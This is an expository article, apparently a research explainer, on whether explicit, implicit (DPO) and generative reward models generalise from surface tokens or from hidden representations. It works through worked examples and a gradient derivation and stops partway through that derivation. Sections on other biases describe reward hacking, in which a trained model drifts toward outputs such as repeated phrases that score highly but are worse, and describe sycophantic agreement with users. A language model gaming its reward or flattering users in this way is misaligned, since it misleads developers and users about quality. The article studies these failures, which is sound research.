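# Do Reward Models Generalise from Surface Tokens or from Hidden Representations?

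## How a language model is turned into a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models want this number because most requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer that a simple rule can check. To build a reward model, they train an existing language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). People or another language model provide the labels.

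The best-known use of the reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes another use, best-of-N selection, for reasoning problems. A language model writes N candidate solutions, the reward model scores them, and the top-scoring one becomes the answer. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions filtering training data and labelling new preference pairs.

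All of these uses involve responses that were not among the training pairs, and the pairs may not settle how the reward model should score them. Suppose that the chosen responses in a training set are the polite ones, and that most of them happen to contain the word "please". A reward model can fit those pairs by responding to politeness or to "please", and the training data alone cannot distinguish the two. Which one it learns seems to depend partly on how the score is computed from the language model.

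### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal V$. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a hidden representation $h$, which is a vector of $D$ numbers. Earlier research, which Razin and colleagues draw on, found that these vectors encode much of the text's meaning.

To get from the vector to a next token, the model uses the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The inner product of a token's row with $h$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is that token's score. The softmax function then exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their sum, which leaves a probability for every token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it:

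$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(U h_{x,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k}$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it.

### Three formulas for the reward

An **explicit reward model** drops the unembedding matrix and puts a linear head in its place, a single trained vector $u$ of the same length as $h$. The reward is the inner product of that vector with the representation of the prompt and the complete response:

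$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

This is the standard reward model of RLHF. Developers usually start it from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations.

An **implicit reward model** keeps the language model as it is and computes the reward from the probabilities:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

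The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed language model, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response's reward is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable.

The formula looks odd until one knows where it comes from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to do RLHF without the reinforcement learning. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved. For any reward function $r$ the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

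$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which is far too expensive to compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. One can therefore replace the reward with the log ratio and fit it directly to preference pairs, without training a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Most people who run DPO want the language model it produces, and the implicit reward model is a by-product.

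Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the implicit reward also splits into one term per token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers use this to derive scores for individual steps from labels on whole solutions, so no one has to annotate each step.

The third type is the **generative reward model**. Here one appends a question to the response and takes the probability of one particular answer:

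$$r_{\text{generative}}(x,y)=\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I)$$

Zhang and colleagues set $I$ to the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used ordinary next-token training to teach the model to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. They also trained a variant that first writes a line-by-line check of the solution; its reward is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks. The reward is a probability of the same token, "Yes", for every response. In the version without written checks, the response's own tokens affect the reward only through the hidden representation, much as in an explicit reward model.

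### The training loss and the measure of success

Explicit and implicit reward models normally share a loss function. It comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. With $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss on a preference pair is

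$$\ell=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response's reward rises above the rejected one's, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response has the higher reward. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the loss, which is why $Z(x)$ could be dropped.

To judge a trained reward model, researchers mostly use accuracy on pairs that it did not train on. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counted as half:

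$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb 1[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)]\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of test pairs, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between the two rewards, so a reward model that gets every pair right by a small margin scores the same as one that gets them right by a large margin.

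### A two-token example

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "Very", "salty" and "fresh", and hidden representations of just two numbers. The prompt is "What is sea water like?", the chosen response is "Very salty" and the rejected one "Very fresh". Suppose that the network computes these vectors, in the explicit and the implicit model alike:

| Text so far | Hidden representation |
|---|---|
| prompt | (1, 0) |
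| prompt + "Very" | (0, 1) |
| prompt + "Very salty" | (2, 1) |
| prompt + "Very fresh" | (0, 2) |

For the explicit reward, let the trained head be $u=(0.5,\,-0.2)$. "Very salty" gets $0.5\times 2-0.2\times 1=0.8$, and "Very fresh" gets $0.5\times 0-0.2\times 2=-0.4$.

The implicit reward takes more steps. Let the rows of the trained unembedding matrix be (0.69, 0) for "Very", (0, 1.79) for "salty" and (0, 0) for "fresh". After the prompt the three scores are 0.69, 0 and 0; their exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so "Very" has probability 2/4. After "Very" the scores are 0, 1.79 and 0, with exponentials 1, 6 and 1, so "salty" has probability 6/8 and "fresh" 1/8. Multiplying along each response gives 0.375 for "Very salty" and 0.0625 for "Very fresh". Let the reference model have had no opinion at all, with every token at 1/3 and each response therefore at 1/9, or about 0.111. With $\beta=0.1$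 the rewards are

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.375}{0.111}\approx 0.12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.0625}{0.111}\approx -0.06$$

Both models rank the pair correctly, so both have accuracy 1 on it. Their losses differ (about 0.26 for the explicit model and 0.61 for the implicit one), but the difference comes from the numbers chosen for this example.

The two sums used different inputs. The explicit reward used the vector at the end of the response and nothing specific to the token "salty". The implicit reward used the vectors before each token and the matrix rows for the tokens themselves, but not the final vector. Replacing "salty" with "briny" therefore changes the explicit reward only through its effect on the representation of the whole text, whereas the implicit reward now uses a different row of the matrix.

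The example also shows that an implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. If the reference model had given "Very salty" a probability of 0.5, the same trained value of 0.375 would be a decline, and the reward would be about −0.03. An implicit reward model can therefore rank a pair correctly even when its language model gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) bases an objection to DPO on this. It argues that the derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the response people prefer is also the more probable one under the optimal model, and that this assumption fails when the reference model makes the preferred response sufficiently less probable than the rejected one. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the language model, but the implicit reward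 can still rank the responses correctly.

### The gap

An explicit and an implicit reward model can be trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They then differ only in the formula for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit formula can represent every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof lets $\pi$ be any distribution, whereas a real network can't represent every distribution. One would still expect the two models to perform about equally well.

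Explicit and implicit reward models both fit the training pairs, but the implicit model usually ranks unseen responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues attribute this to implicit models relying more heavily on particular tokens. Others have suspected that an implicit model does worse because it must generate good responses as well as recognise them.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured the gap systematically. They trained both types of reward model from three instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF (both labelled by people). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries and long answers to questions. In a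 second set of tests, they changed only the prompts or only the responses. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news. To change the responses, they tested on new responses to UltraFeedback prompts, written by Llama 3 8B.

On data like the training data there was nothing between the two types; the explicit model came out ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets it was ahead in over 90%. Across five such settings the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The models trained on HH-RLHF show the pattern at its widest:

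| Starting model | Own test set: implicit | Own test set: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

In the Gemma-7B row, the implicit model was better by more than three points on familiar data but still did worse on the rest, so general weakness cannot fully explain why it did worse there.

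A difference of a few points in a reward model's accuracy can affect the language model trained with it. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

The study's comparison is slightly less clean than the one described above, because the models differed in more than the formula. Lin and colleagues tuned each type separately on UltraFeedback, which is fair to both, but they ended up training the explicit models for one pass over the data and the implicit ones for two, at a fifth of the learning rate. The results also include exceptions. A Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena scored about a point higher with the implicit reward on UltraFeedback and on Nectar,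 another chat dataset, and 73.6 against 62.0 on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark.

That last exception may be more than noise. With newer models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues also found that the implicit type scored higher, 72.0% to 62.1%, when they trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code. On held-out chat from the same source as the training data, it scored lower, 64.6% to 75.2%, whereas Lin and colleagues had found no consistent difference on familiar data. So the gap is real, but its size depends on the set-up, and it reverses with some changes of test data.

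More recent figures come from Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, a benchmark of 1,097 items on which they tested 24 reward models. Each item has four responses to one request in clearly different styles, say terse and legalistic or chatty and long. For each response there is a prompt that makes it the right choice, in three different wordings. A reward model has to notice what the prompt asks for, since no response is best in general. In pairwise accuracy, averaged over chat, writing, reasoning and safety, the best of the 24 was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, with 70.0%. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored by its implicit reward, reached 55.4%, not much above guessing. (Under the stricter best-of-N measure, in which the right response must beat all three others, the figures are 49.2% and 31.1%.)

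The comparison doesn't show that the explicit formula accounts for all of those 14.6 points, because the two models also differ in their base language model and preference data. Another explicit model in the same test, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, which is chance level.

The same results include a better comparison. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Tulu models, also released an explicit reward model of the same size and family, which Zhou and Li measured at 62.7%. Its model card, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM*, lists the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B as its starting point, and its repository page, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM*, lists the Tulu 3 8B preference mixture as its dataset. The DPO model probably learned from the same mixture, since *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a DPO-style stage of preference tuning on comparisons between the fine-tuned model's own responses and those of other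 language models. Within this family, the gap is 7.3 points, half of the headline difference, and some of that could still come from training settings. Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts, not the responses, so their benchmark doesn't directly test whether the implicit model was following the words of the responses or their meaning.

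## What counts as a superficial cue, and which changes of test data reveal one

Testing whether a reward model follows the words of a response or its meaning requires changing the words while keeping the meaning. Suppose we replace "please" with "would you mind" in the polite responses from the earlier example. Politeness still separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, but the word "please" no longer does. The reward model will therefore rank the pairs as before if it learned politeness, but not if it learned "please".

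A **token-level cue** is a pattern in a response's tokens that predicts the preference label in training but does not make the response better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, point out an example in the RewardBench benchmark. In all of its mathematics pairs, the chosen response puts its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the rejected response puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could rank every pair correctly without checking any mathematics.

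Some cues come from the habits of the people who make the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled this with a person who draws examples from an unbiased source, where a given word occurs equally often with both labels. Whenever the word turns up with the label that seems wrong for it, the person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples in the resulting dataset that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is

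$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The share is one half with no discarding and two thirds with $r=0.5$. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't lower it.

Other cues arise by chance. Suppose that 32,000 words have nothing to do with quality and that each occurs in five responses. If each of those responses is equally likely to be chosen or rejected, about 1 in 32 of the words, or 1,000, will occur only in chosen responses. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) proves a lower bound on the expected number of these accidental cues that grows in proportion to the number of uninformative tokens. More data does reduce their number.

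We can't tell from word counts whether a regularity is "what makes the response better". Gardner and colleagues avoid that judgement by calling every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, at least in tasks that require understanding language. Even the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review counts as spurious, since the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers this rule too coarse. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" is a superficial cue in the sense used here, and recognising that takes some knowledge of the task.

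### Testing by ranking

Wu and colleagues use a test that doesn't require anyone to know which cue a reward model has picked up. Write $\tilde y^+$ and $\tilde y^-$ for reworded versions of the chosen and the rejected response. If the reward model follows meaning, the ranking should be the same before and after:

$$\mathbb 1[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)]=\mathbb 1[r(x,\tilde y^+)>r(x,\tilde y^-)]$$

They compare rankings rather than scores because scores can change for good reasons. Putting quotation marks around a response doesn't change its meaning, but one could reasonably consider it worse style and expect a lower score. If both responses get the same quotation marks, their ranking should not change.

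Wu and colleagues report the fall in accuracy, which can hide changes in individual rankings. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewording turns 15 correct rankings into wrong ones and 15 wrong ones into correct ones. Accuracy is still 70%, although 30 rankings have changed. A changed ranking also doesn't prove that the model relied on a superficial cue, because a pair with almost equal rewards can flip after any small disturbance. Comparing two reward models on the same reworded pairs partly avoids these problems.

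A useless reward model can also pass the test, for instance by giving every response the same reward. Wu and colleagues describe their test as complementary to sensitivity tests, which change the meaning and check whether the reward model's output changes too.

### Other biases, and reward hacking

*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as attributes that reward models often favour. Length is not tied to any particular token. A reward model that prefers the longer response keeps its ranking under any paraphrase that leaves that response longer, so the ranking test can miss this bias. Formatting is a borderline case because a reader sees a bulleted list as layout, but a reward model receives it as particular tokens, such as hyphens and line breaks. The `\boxed{}` regularity counts as a token-level cue because exchanging a few tokens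 removes it.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features under study are known. Length may not always meet this definition, because it is partly informative about quality.

Sycophancy, a preference for agreement with the user, is a bias towards a meaning rather than particular words. A reward model with this bias will favour both "You're right" and "I see it the same way", so it can pass the ranking test and still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes sycophancy as a superficial trait, along with verbosity and formatting. That grouping suits a survey of what language models exploit, but it would be misleading here, because a reward model that relied on meaning instead of tokens might apply a preference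 for agreement more consistently.

A token-level cue is a fault in the reward model and exists before anyone trains against it. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for something that happens later, when training shifts a language model towards outputs that receive a high reward but are worse by the standard that developers care about. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes how such a cue can lead to reward hacking. A few training examples with a spurious pattern could be enough to make the learned reward favour text containing it. In one run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear often in the generated text, and the paper suggests that blocking particular tokens would merely lead the model to others. Reward hacking can also happen without a token-level cue, for example when the reward model favours agreement, and a cue need not lead to hacking if developers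 only use the reward model to filter existing data.

### Kinds of test data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which one trains a model and the data on which one tests it. For a reward model trained on general chat, the relevant cases are these:

| Test data | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | the individual prompts and responses, but not their source | held-out chat pairs |
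| Token-level shift | the tokens of the responses, but not their meaning | held-out chat pairs with paraphrased or translated responses |
| Domain shift | the kind of task | pairs about mathematics or code |

The same test set can count as a different kind of shift depending on the training data. Razin and colleagues also trained reward models on mathematics, and for those models chat is the domain shift. They count the mathematics part of RewardBench as a token-level shift from their training set, RewardMATH. This is a looser use of the term, because neither dataset is a rewording of the other and they may differ in more than their tokens. The mathematics part is also the part of RewardBench with the `\boxed{}` regularity, so accuracy there may depend partly on how a reward model responds to the two answer formats.

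The new chat pairs in an in-distribution test contain apologies, recipes and explanations much like those in training, but in sentences that the training set doesn't contain. Razin and colleagues therefore regard in-distribution testing as closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift.

Some superficial cues come from the habits of the people who made the data. These habits affect training and test pairs alike, so a reward model gains accuracy by relying on such cues. Gardner and colleagues note that these artefacts can produce high performance on test data from the same source. Other cues are chance regularities in the training set, which mostly disappear in new pairs, so relying on them lowers accuracy. Whether reliance on tokens helps or hurts in-distribution accuracy depends on which effect is larger. Small training sets contain more chance regularities, and Razin and colleagues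 trained their chat models on only 2,000 pairs.

### Where wording and meaning are hard to separate

In one of RewardBench's geometry problems, the correct answer is 76° and the rejected response gives 90°. Changing that one number can make a right answer wrong, so it should change a reward model's score substantially. The same goes for adding "not" to "The water is safe to drink".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe words like "not" as necessary but not sufficient. Removing the word is likely to change the label, but its presence alone doesn't determine the label. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, so one can test for reliance on it by swapping in another name. Swapping out "not" doesn't work as a test, because the ranking is supposed to change. To detect whether a reward model ignores the word's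 context, for example by giving a lower score to every response that contains "not", one needs examples that contain the word but have different labels.

Joshi and colleagues warn that results from such examples depend on how researchers build them. They tested whether a language model, RoBERTa-large, would wrongly infer one sentence from another because the two share most of their words. It scored 56.2% on misleading cases from a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on those from an ordinary one. The purpose-built cases also require knowledge of constructions that are rare in the ordinary set, so the lower score doesn't measure reliance on shared words alone.

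Razin and colleagues allow that implicit reward models might do worse for a separate reason when the decisive word comes last, because they also use the representations of the unfinished response, which can't reflect a reversal that hasn't happened yet.

Whether a token is a superficial cue depends on the prompt, so a list of suspicious words could not replace the definition. Some prompts have a single right answer. If the question is which country has Canberra as its capital, a paraphrase of the answer must keep "Australia" and can change only the words around it. (Of 40 paraphrases that Razin and colleagues checked by hand, the one invalid case was of this kind.) A reward model is correct to reward "Australia" here, but it would be relying on a cue if it rewarded the word in answers to unrelated questions.

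Paraphrase tests are harder to interpret when preferences concern style. Two letters of condolence may convey the same facts while one is tactful and the other clumsy, and that difference is part of their quality. A language model that paraphrases both may well give them the same competent style, removing the difference on which the label was based. If a reward model then ranks the pair differently, that is not an error. Test sets with many such pairs will overstate the reliance on tokens, though this should affect explicit and implicit models alike.

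Translation usually replaces more tokens than paraphrase does, but translating only the responses pairs an English prompt with French replies. Most users would rate both replies lower but could still prefer the same one. The translated replies make no sense for some prompts, such as a request to translate a sentence into German, and Razin and colleagues removed prompts that contained "translate" or "translation". A reward model may also fail on French simply because its underlying language model represents French poorly.

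*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested a reward model on summaries, translating the prompts and the responses separately. Accuracy fell more with translated responses than with translated prompts. The reward model may have relied on the words of the response, or it may have judged text in other languages badly. Paraphrasing within English avoids this ambiguity but leaves more of the original tokens in place.

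### The thesis in premises

Razin and colleagues explain the gap between explicit and implicit reward models by a difference in how strongly each depends on wording. Explicit reward models can respond to wording too, since hidden representations also carry some surface information.

1. Training moves explicit rewards according to the similarity of representations. An unseen response gains reward if its representation aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive this for a network whose representations stay fixed. It would be wrong as an account of ordinary training if, once the whole network trains, the initial similarities failed to predict which unseen responses gain reward.

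2. Representations encode meaning more than wording. The relevant part of the representation is the direction that leads from the rejected response to the chosen one. If paraphrasing both responses often reversed that direction, the premise would fail, even if each paraphrase stayed fairly close to its original.

3. Training moves implicit rewards according to token identity as well. To refute this, one could take unseen responses whose representations are equally similar to those of the training responses, but which share different numbers of tokens with them. The premise would be false if the shared tokens made no difference to the change in reward.

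4. So implicit reward models transfer worse to new wording. This follows only if the effect of token identity is large enough to change rankings. The counter-evidence would be an explicit and an implicit reward model, built from the same language model and fitted equally well to the same pairs, that kept their rankings equally often under paraphrase.

If explicit reward models outperformed implicit ones on paraphrased responses, that would support the conclusion but would not show that token identity caused the gap, since implicit models might do worse for some other reason. Domain shifts provide a further check, because a new kind of task changes what the responses are about as well as their tokens, and the argument gives no reason to expect a distinct advantage for explicit models there. If explicit models were ahead by the same amount on every kind of test data, that would suggest that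 implicit models are generally weaker, not that they rely particularly on tokens.

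## How one training step changes the reward of other responses

Razin and colleagues derive the two premises about how training changes explicit and implicit rewards using little more than the chain rule.

A reward model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For one preference pair, the gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the rate at which the loss grows as each parameter grows. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the parameters, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. All responses share the same parameters, so a step on one pair also changes the rewards of responses outside it. Researchers call the study of these side effects learning dynamics. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, ICLR 2025) examines how an update on one example changes a language model's confidence on another, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025)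 does the same for models that handle images as well as text.

Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be an unseen prompt and response. For a small learning rate, the change in their reward is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\,\nabla\ell(x,y^+,y^-)\big\rangle$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the parameters only through the two rewards, so its gradient is

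$$\nabla\ell=-g\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\big)$$

The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1. It is one half when the two rewards are equal and close to 0 when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Substituting gives

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\,\big\langle\nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\,\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

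In both explicit and implicit reward models, a training step raises the reward of an unseen response if the parameter changes that would raise its reward resemble those that raise the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The two types differ only in the gradient $\nabla r$.

To work out $\nabla r$, Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. Training then adjusts only the linear head $u$ of an explicit model, or the unembedding matrix $U$ of an implicit one.

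### The explicit model

The explicit reward is $\langle u,h\rangle$, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is simply $h$. Therefore

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

The equation is exact because the reward is linear in $u$. The tokens of the three responses affect it only through their representations.

In the sea-water example, "Very salty" had the vector (2, 1) and "Very fresh" had (0, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). The rewards were 0.8 and −0.4, so $g=\sigma(-1.2)\approx0.23$. Suppose the network represents the unseen response "Very briny" as (1.8, 1.1), close to "Very salty". The inner product of this vector with the difference is 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step raises the reward of "Very briny" by about $0.1\times0.23\times2.5\approx0.06$, even if the word "briny" never occurred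 in training.

Accuracy depends on the gap between two rewards. For an unseen pair $\bar y^+,\bar y^-$, one training step changes this gap by $\eta g$ times the inner product of $h_{\bar x,\bar y^+}-h_{\bar x,\bar y^-}$ with $h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}$. Any component shared by all representations cancels in both differences, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The step helps when the direction from the worse response's representation to the better one's is similar in both pairs.

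This direction depends on the structure of the representations, and the equation does not guarantee that it reflects meaning. If the chosen and rejected representations differ mainly because of wording, the explicit model will reward the same difference in unseen responses.

### The implicit model

The reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient of the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the gradient of $\ln\pi(\bar y\mid\bar x)$, which is a sum over tokens. Take one token $a$ of the unseen response. Let $h$ be the representation of the text before it and $p_w$ the probability that the model gives each token $w$ at that point. Since $\ln p_a$ is the score $\langle U_a,h\rangle$ minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials, its gradient with respect to the row of token $w$ is

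$$\nabla_{U_w}\ln p_a=\big(\mathbb 1[w=a]-p_w\big)\,h$$

A training step that makes $a$ more probable therefore adds a multiple of $h$ to the row for $a$ and subtracts multiples of $h$ from all other rows, in proportion to their probabilities.

Now take a token $b$ of a training response, with representation $h'$ and probabilities $q_w$ before it. Multiplying the two gradients row by row and adding up gives $\rho\,\langle h,h'\rangle$, where

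$$\rho=\sum_w\big(\mathbb 1[w=a]-p_w\big)\big(\mathbb 1[w=b]-q_w\big)=\mathbb 1[a=b]-q_a-p_b+\sum_w p_wq_w$$

Every token of the unseen response meets every token of the chosen and the rejected response in this way. With $\rho_{k,l}(v)$ for the coefficient between the $k$-th token of $\bar y$ and the $l$-th token of $v$, the whole change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\left(\sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|}\sum_{l=1}^{|y^+|}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|}\sum_{l=1}^{|y^-|}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\right)$$

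If all three responses are 100 tokens long, the formula has 20,000 terms. Representations still matter through the inner products, but each inner product is now multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens.

The four parts of the coefficient describe what happens to $a$ when a training step makes $b$ more probable, assuming that the two contexts have similar representations:

- The token match $\mathbb 1[a=b]$ equals one if $a$ and $b$ are the same token. The step then raises the score of $a$ directly.
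- The term $-q_a$ is the probability of $a$ in the training context. The step lowers the scores of all tokens there in proportion to their probabilities, so a likely alternative to $b$ loses more than an unlikely one.
- The term $-p_b$ is the probability of $b$ in the unseen context. The score of $b$ rises there too. Probabilities must add up to one, so this takes probability away from $a$, and it takes more if $b$ was already likely.
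- The overlap $\sum_wp_wq_w$ is large when both contexts make the same tokens likely. The step lowers the scores of these tokens, many of which compete with $a$, and $a$ regains some probability.

All four effects have the opposite sign for a token of the rejected response. They would also reverse if the inner product of the two representations were negative, but this seems to be rare. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of DPO by some of the same researchers, found that more than 99% of the inner products between representations from different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

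When $a$ and $b$ are the same token, the coefficient can't be negative, because it equals

$$(1-p_a)(1-q_a)+\sum_{w\neq a}p_wq_w$$

It shrinks to zero if the token was certain in both contexts. For example, when the first half of a word allows only one ending, the second half contributes almost nothing.

When the tokens $a$ and $b$ differ, the match term is zero, so the remaining terms determine the coefficient's sign. If the two contexts give the same probabilities, the coefficient is $\sum_wp_w^2-p_a-p_b$. The sum of squares is never larger than the largest single probability, so the coefficient can't be positive if either $a$ or $b$ is the most likely token. This is typically the case for interchangeable words, because each is a likely continuation wherever the other is. The coefficient can be positive when a third token is the most likely. For example, if the third token has a probability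 of 0.9 and $a$ and $b$ have 0.05 each, the coefficient is about +0.7.

### "Yes", "certainly" and "no"

Suppose a user's prompt is "May I bring a dog?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "yes", 0.4 to "certainly" and 0.2 to "no". In the training pair, "yes" is the chosen response and "no" is the rejected one. "Certainly" is an unseen response to the same prompt.

All three responses share one context, so the overlap is $0.4^2+0.4^2+0.2^2=0.36$ throughout. The coefficient of "certainly" with "yes" is

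$$0-0.4-0.4+0.36=-0.44$$

and with "no" it is

$$0-0.4-0.2+0.36=-0.24$$

The change in reward is the difference between the two coefficients, $-0.44-(-0.24)=-0.20$, in units of $\eta g\beta^2\lVert h\rVert^2$. The reward of "certainly" therefore falls, although it means the same as "yes", whose reward the training step raised. For "yes" itself, the token match adds 1 to the coefficient with "yes", which becomes $1-0.4-0.4+0.36=+0.56$.

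An explicit model has a separate vector for the prompt with each answer. Let these be (1, 1) for "yes", (0.9, 1.1) for "certainly" and (−1, 1) for "no". The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (2, 0), and the two models compare as follows:

| Response | $\rho$ with "yes" | $\rho$ with "no" | Change in implicit reward (units of $\eta g\beta^2\lVert h\rVert^2$) | Change in explicit reward (units of $\eta g$) |
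|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +0.56 | −0.24 | +0.80 | +2.0 |
| "certainly" | −0.44 | −0.24 | −0.20 | +1.8 |
| "no" | −0.24 | +0.96 | −1.20 | −2.0 |

The last two columns use different units, so only their signs can be compared. The explicit result also depends on the vector the network assigns to "certainly". If that vector were close to the one for "no", the explicit model would lower the reward of "certainly" as well.

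It would be easy to conclude from the table that implicit models punish synonyms, but the example is subtler than that. For one-token responses, $-q_a$ and the overlap are the same for the chosen and the rejected token, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

$$\mathbb 1[\bar y=y^+]-\mathbb 1[\bar y=y^-]+\pi(y^-\mid\bar x)-\pi(y^+\mid\bar x)$$

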